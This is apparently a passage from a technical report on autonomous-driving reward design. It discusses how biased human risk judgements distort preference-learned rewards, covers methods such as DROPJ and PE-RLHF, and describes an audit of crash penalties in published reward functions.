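| 0.625 | 1.54 s | 2.24 s | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 s | 2.35 s | 0.13 |
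| 0.4 | 1.77 s | 2.46 s | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 s | 2.69 s | 0.16 |

The expected loss is smallest at 0.4, the harmonic mean of the two values, which the engineer finds by averaging 1/b to get 2.5 and then inverting the result. The ordinary average, 0.625, is a worse choice because following too closely increases the loss more than following too far back. Even a rough correction removes most of the expected loss here.

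The calculation relies on b being the same in every situation, but the perception experiments contradict this. Drivers seem too bold about headway and too cautious about turning across oncoming traffic. Suppose b is 0.25 for headway and 2 for turning. If an engineer divides every risk weight by 0.25, the car will follow at the right distance but treat each turn as eight times as dangerous as it is, and may wait a very long time at junctions. The engineer therefore needs a separate b for each type of manoeuvre, and perhaps for fog, rain and darkness.

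To measure each one, researchers must ask raters to estimate crash risks for clips whose objective risk is known, and these estimates may not match the sense of danger behind the raters' comparisons. A correction also cannot help at headways so long that raters feel no risk.

### Reasons ranked by severity

Raters could also explain their choices. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, describe DROPJ, a method that gives more weight to an answer when the rater gives safety as the reason. They tested it in a car-racing video game and in a harder version with potholes and other cars.

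The researchers first recorded 600 to 800 games, in which they mostly drove safely but sometimes made mistakes on purpose. They used the recordings to train a neural network as an imperfect simulator that predicts what happens after each action. A person then drove in the simulator for a few minutes, again including some unsafe driving. The system cut these drives into short clips and showed them to a rater in pairs. The rater judged whether the car was safe in each clip, and chose a preferred clip only if both were safe.

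| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Preferred clip | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No question | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | First | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | 0.5 |
| No | No | No question | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Second | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | No question | 0 |

The label is the probability that the reward model should assign to the first clip being chosen. By the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1, however much the rater liked the first clip. A label of 1 corresponds to no finite difference, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of safe and unsafe clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that their reward models therefore prioritize safety. The proof shows that safety answers influence the model more while its predictions are uncertain, but it doesn't guarantee how the finished car will drive.

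In the harder game, the rater names the most serious problem in either clip, and only that problem determines the label. For instance, hitting a car could rank above hitting a pothole, which could rank above driving on the grass.

In the simple game, with 500 answers each, a car trained with reasons spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on comparisons alone (p = .004, or .02 when raters could also call a pair equal). It slowed down for bends and collected fewer points than the car trained on comparisons with ties. The extra questions raised the time per pair from 7.1 to 7.9 seconds. These results come from ten test drives per model and mostly one rater's answers.

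In the harder game, ranking all three dangers above ordinary preferences reduced collisions with cars, but the car hit more potholes and drove on the grass more often than when all reasons had equal weight. The researchers explain that ordinary preferences also carried information about safety, because the rater had disliked clips in which the car headed towards an obstacle without reaching it. Giving those preferences less weight discarded some of that information. The dangers also affected one another. When the researchers lowered the weight on hitting cars, the car hit more potholes too, because collisions pushed it into them.

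### Wrong answers about safety

Kazantzidis and colleagues also tested the method with false answers. They randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars had stayed on the road. The car trained with reasons lost some points but still kept off the grass, while the cars trained on plain comparisons became much worse. Every method failed when they falsified answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, though DROPJ still worked with errors in up to about 10% of these answers and failed above 15%.

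If lay raters misjudge road risk, their errors will be of this second kind and will tend to go in the same direction. Anyone can see whether a car is on the grass, which may explain why a second person who answered the same questions disagreed with the first on only 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip, compared with 23% of the others. But if the clips showed a car following another at gaps of 1.31 and 2.0 seconds, most raters would probably call both safe and then often prefer the shorter gap for convenience.

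The researchers' proposed check for mistakes would not catch this either. It trains several reward models on earlier answers, which are supposed to be correct, and flags a new answer that differs from their predictions. If the earlier answers contain the same error, the check will miss it in new answers and may flag correct ones.

An engineer could avoid the problem by using software to check safety. The software could compute the gap from the recorded positions and compare it with the minimum distance. Lay raters would then only say which of two acceptable clips they prefer. Expert raters could judge hazards that are hard to compute, such as a child about to run into the road.

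### Human feedback with a physical model

Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, designed a training method called PE-RLHF for the case where human feedback gets worse. A person supervises the car during training and takes over when necessary. A physics-based traffic model also proposes an action. The system uses several neural networks to estimate the long-term value of both actions, then executes the one with the higher value.

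The researchers give a theoretical guarantee that the resulting planner does at least as well as the physical model, even if the person giving feedback is tired or distracted. They also report that PE-RLHF was safer and more efficient than earlier methods when the quality of human feedback varied. The feedback consisted of takeovers and demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to comparisons.

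The value estimates can reveal a distracted supervisor's mistakes, but an error that every supervisor shares is harder to detect because the system learns these estimates partly from human feedback. Suppose the person keeps a headway of 1.31 seconds and the physical model gives 1.5. By the true values in the car-following example, 1.5 seconds is better, with a loss of 0.36 instead of 0.81. But if the value estimates also reflect only a quarter of the risk, 1.31 seconds looks slightly better and the system chooses it. The physical model is also only as good a standard as its settings, which in car-following models usually include a desired headway that an engineer has to choose.

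### Adding simulated collisions to the reward

Other methods add safety scores that do not depend on human feedback. In DriveDPO, which Yang and colleagues review, engineers build preference pairs based on how closely a trajectory resembles human driving and how well it scores on safety rules. They aim to reject trajectories that look human but are dangerous. TakeAD, which Yang and colleagues also review, builds its pairs from moments when an expert took over or the automated system disengaged. Many reinforcement-learning systems compute rewards directly from collisions, time to collision and progress.

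An engineer can do something similar with a reward model learned from lay comparisons, by subtracting C times the simulated crash probability from every score. This counts some of the risk twice, because the raters already considered it in their comparisons. Knox and colleagues list such overlaps among their warning signs of a badly designed reward.

In the car-following example, however, the overlap does little harm. The total weight on risk becomes C·(1 + b). With b = 0.25, the car follows at 2.11 seconds, close to the best headway of 2.0. For any b between 0 and 1, the headway stays between 2.0 and 2.35 seconds and the loss never exceeds 0.10, so the engineer does not need to know the exact value of b within this range. The method does worse if raters exaggerate the risk, with a headway of 2.80 seconds at b = 4.

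This works only if C is reasonable and the simulator gives accurate crash probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the planner. A simulator may predict one planner's crash rate correctly and still be wrong about the next planner's, because the new planner might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model. Their argument applies most strongly to very rare events. A simulator could still be good enough to show that a crash is several times as likely at 1.3 seconds as at 2.0.

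### Auditing the finished reward

Each of these methods produces a reward function, and it is worth checking how much progress would offset a crash under that function. Knox and colleagues did this for published reward functions hand-written for reinforcement learning. They reviewed 19 papers on automated driving and examined ten in detail, writing to the authors for missing information. They had enough information to audit nine of the ten.

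The researchers compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashing car a higher total.

The reason is that the penalty for a crash was often tiny compared with the reward for moving. The table converts some of these penalties into distance, using the settings and driving speeds from the audit.

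| Task | Penalty for a crash | Reward for driving | Distance that earns back the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, first system | 0.00002 for total damage | 1 per metre | 0.02 mm |
| Roundabout | 10 | 4.9 per tenth of a second at 18 km/h | 1 m |
| City driving, second system | 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 60 per tenth of a second at 60 km/h | 2.8 m |

These functions do not make a car seek out crashes. A crash also ends the drive in these tasks, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route, and some of the functions penalize leaving the lane. But near the destination little of the route is left, so a car that crashes there loses almost no reward.

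For the two functions that preferred the parked car, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. One was for crossing an intersection. A successful crossing scored 0.8, staying put until time ran out scored −1, and a crash halfway scored −10.1. If P is the chance of success, driving and staying put are equally good when

−1 = 0.8·P − 10.1·(1 − P)

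This gives P = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Because a crossing is about 20 m long, a car that crashed every 110 m would be acceptable under this function. Under the other function, one crash per kilometre would be acceptable. The researchers estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 or 17.

The functions date from 2017 to 2020, and one was for a racing game, where real-world safety does not matter. The researchers had to assume some speeds and route lengths, but no plausible change to those assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap.

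Crash penalties were set low partly on purpose, because with a high penalty a system that still drives badly may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. All eight groups that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This method can hide a bad trade-off until the car encounters a situation that nobody tested.

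The same audit works on a reward model learned from comparisons. A model trained only on crash-free clips may give a meaningless score to a crash, but an engineer can run the audit without showing it one. Suppose the model gives equal scores to waiting behind a tractor and to overtaking it, and overtaking saves 10 seconds but, in simulation, adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash. Equal scores then equate one crash with saving a million seconds, or about 12 days, which is worth about $5,600 at $20 an hour. If one in ten such crashes kills someone, the official value of the deaths alone is $1.16 million per crash, about 200 times as much.

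The audit does not show whether the raters misjudged the risk or accepted it. The engineer may not need to know this to decide whether to put the car on the road, because a weight on risk that is 200 times too low is unacceptable either way. To correct the model, though, the engineer still has to choose a weight, and passing the audit in one situation does not show that the model will pass in others.

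### Data needs and failures

The methods fail in different circumstances, so an engineer can use several at once.

| Method | Data needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | Measured response time and braking, and an assumed limit on how hard the car ahead brakes | Someone chooses figures that allow short gaps, or the car ahead brakes harder than assumed |
| Rules ranked above preferences | Traffic rules written as formulas, and comparisons of rule-following drives | No rule covers the danger, or every option breaks a rule |
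| Risks from data, trade-offs from people | Crash probability for each manoeuvre, and choices between stated risks | The probabilities are wrong, or people misread them |
| Correcting raters' answers | Raters' risk estimates for clips of known risk, for each type of manoeuvre | b varies between situations, or raters feel no risk at all |
| Reasons ranked by severity | A judgement of whether each clip is safe, and an order of dangers | Raters call a dangerous clip safe |
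| Human feedback with a physical model | A human supervisor, a traffic model and estimates of long-term value | The value estimates contain the supervisor's error |
| Simulated collisions added to the reward | A simulator with realistic crash rates, and a price for a crash | The simulator leaves out how real drivers react, or the price is wrong |
| Audit of the reward | Scores for chosen manoeuvres, their crash probabilities and an acceptable price for a crash | The audit misses the situations in which the reward is wrong |
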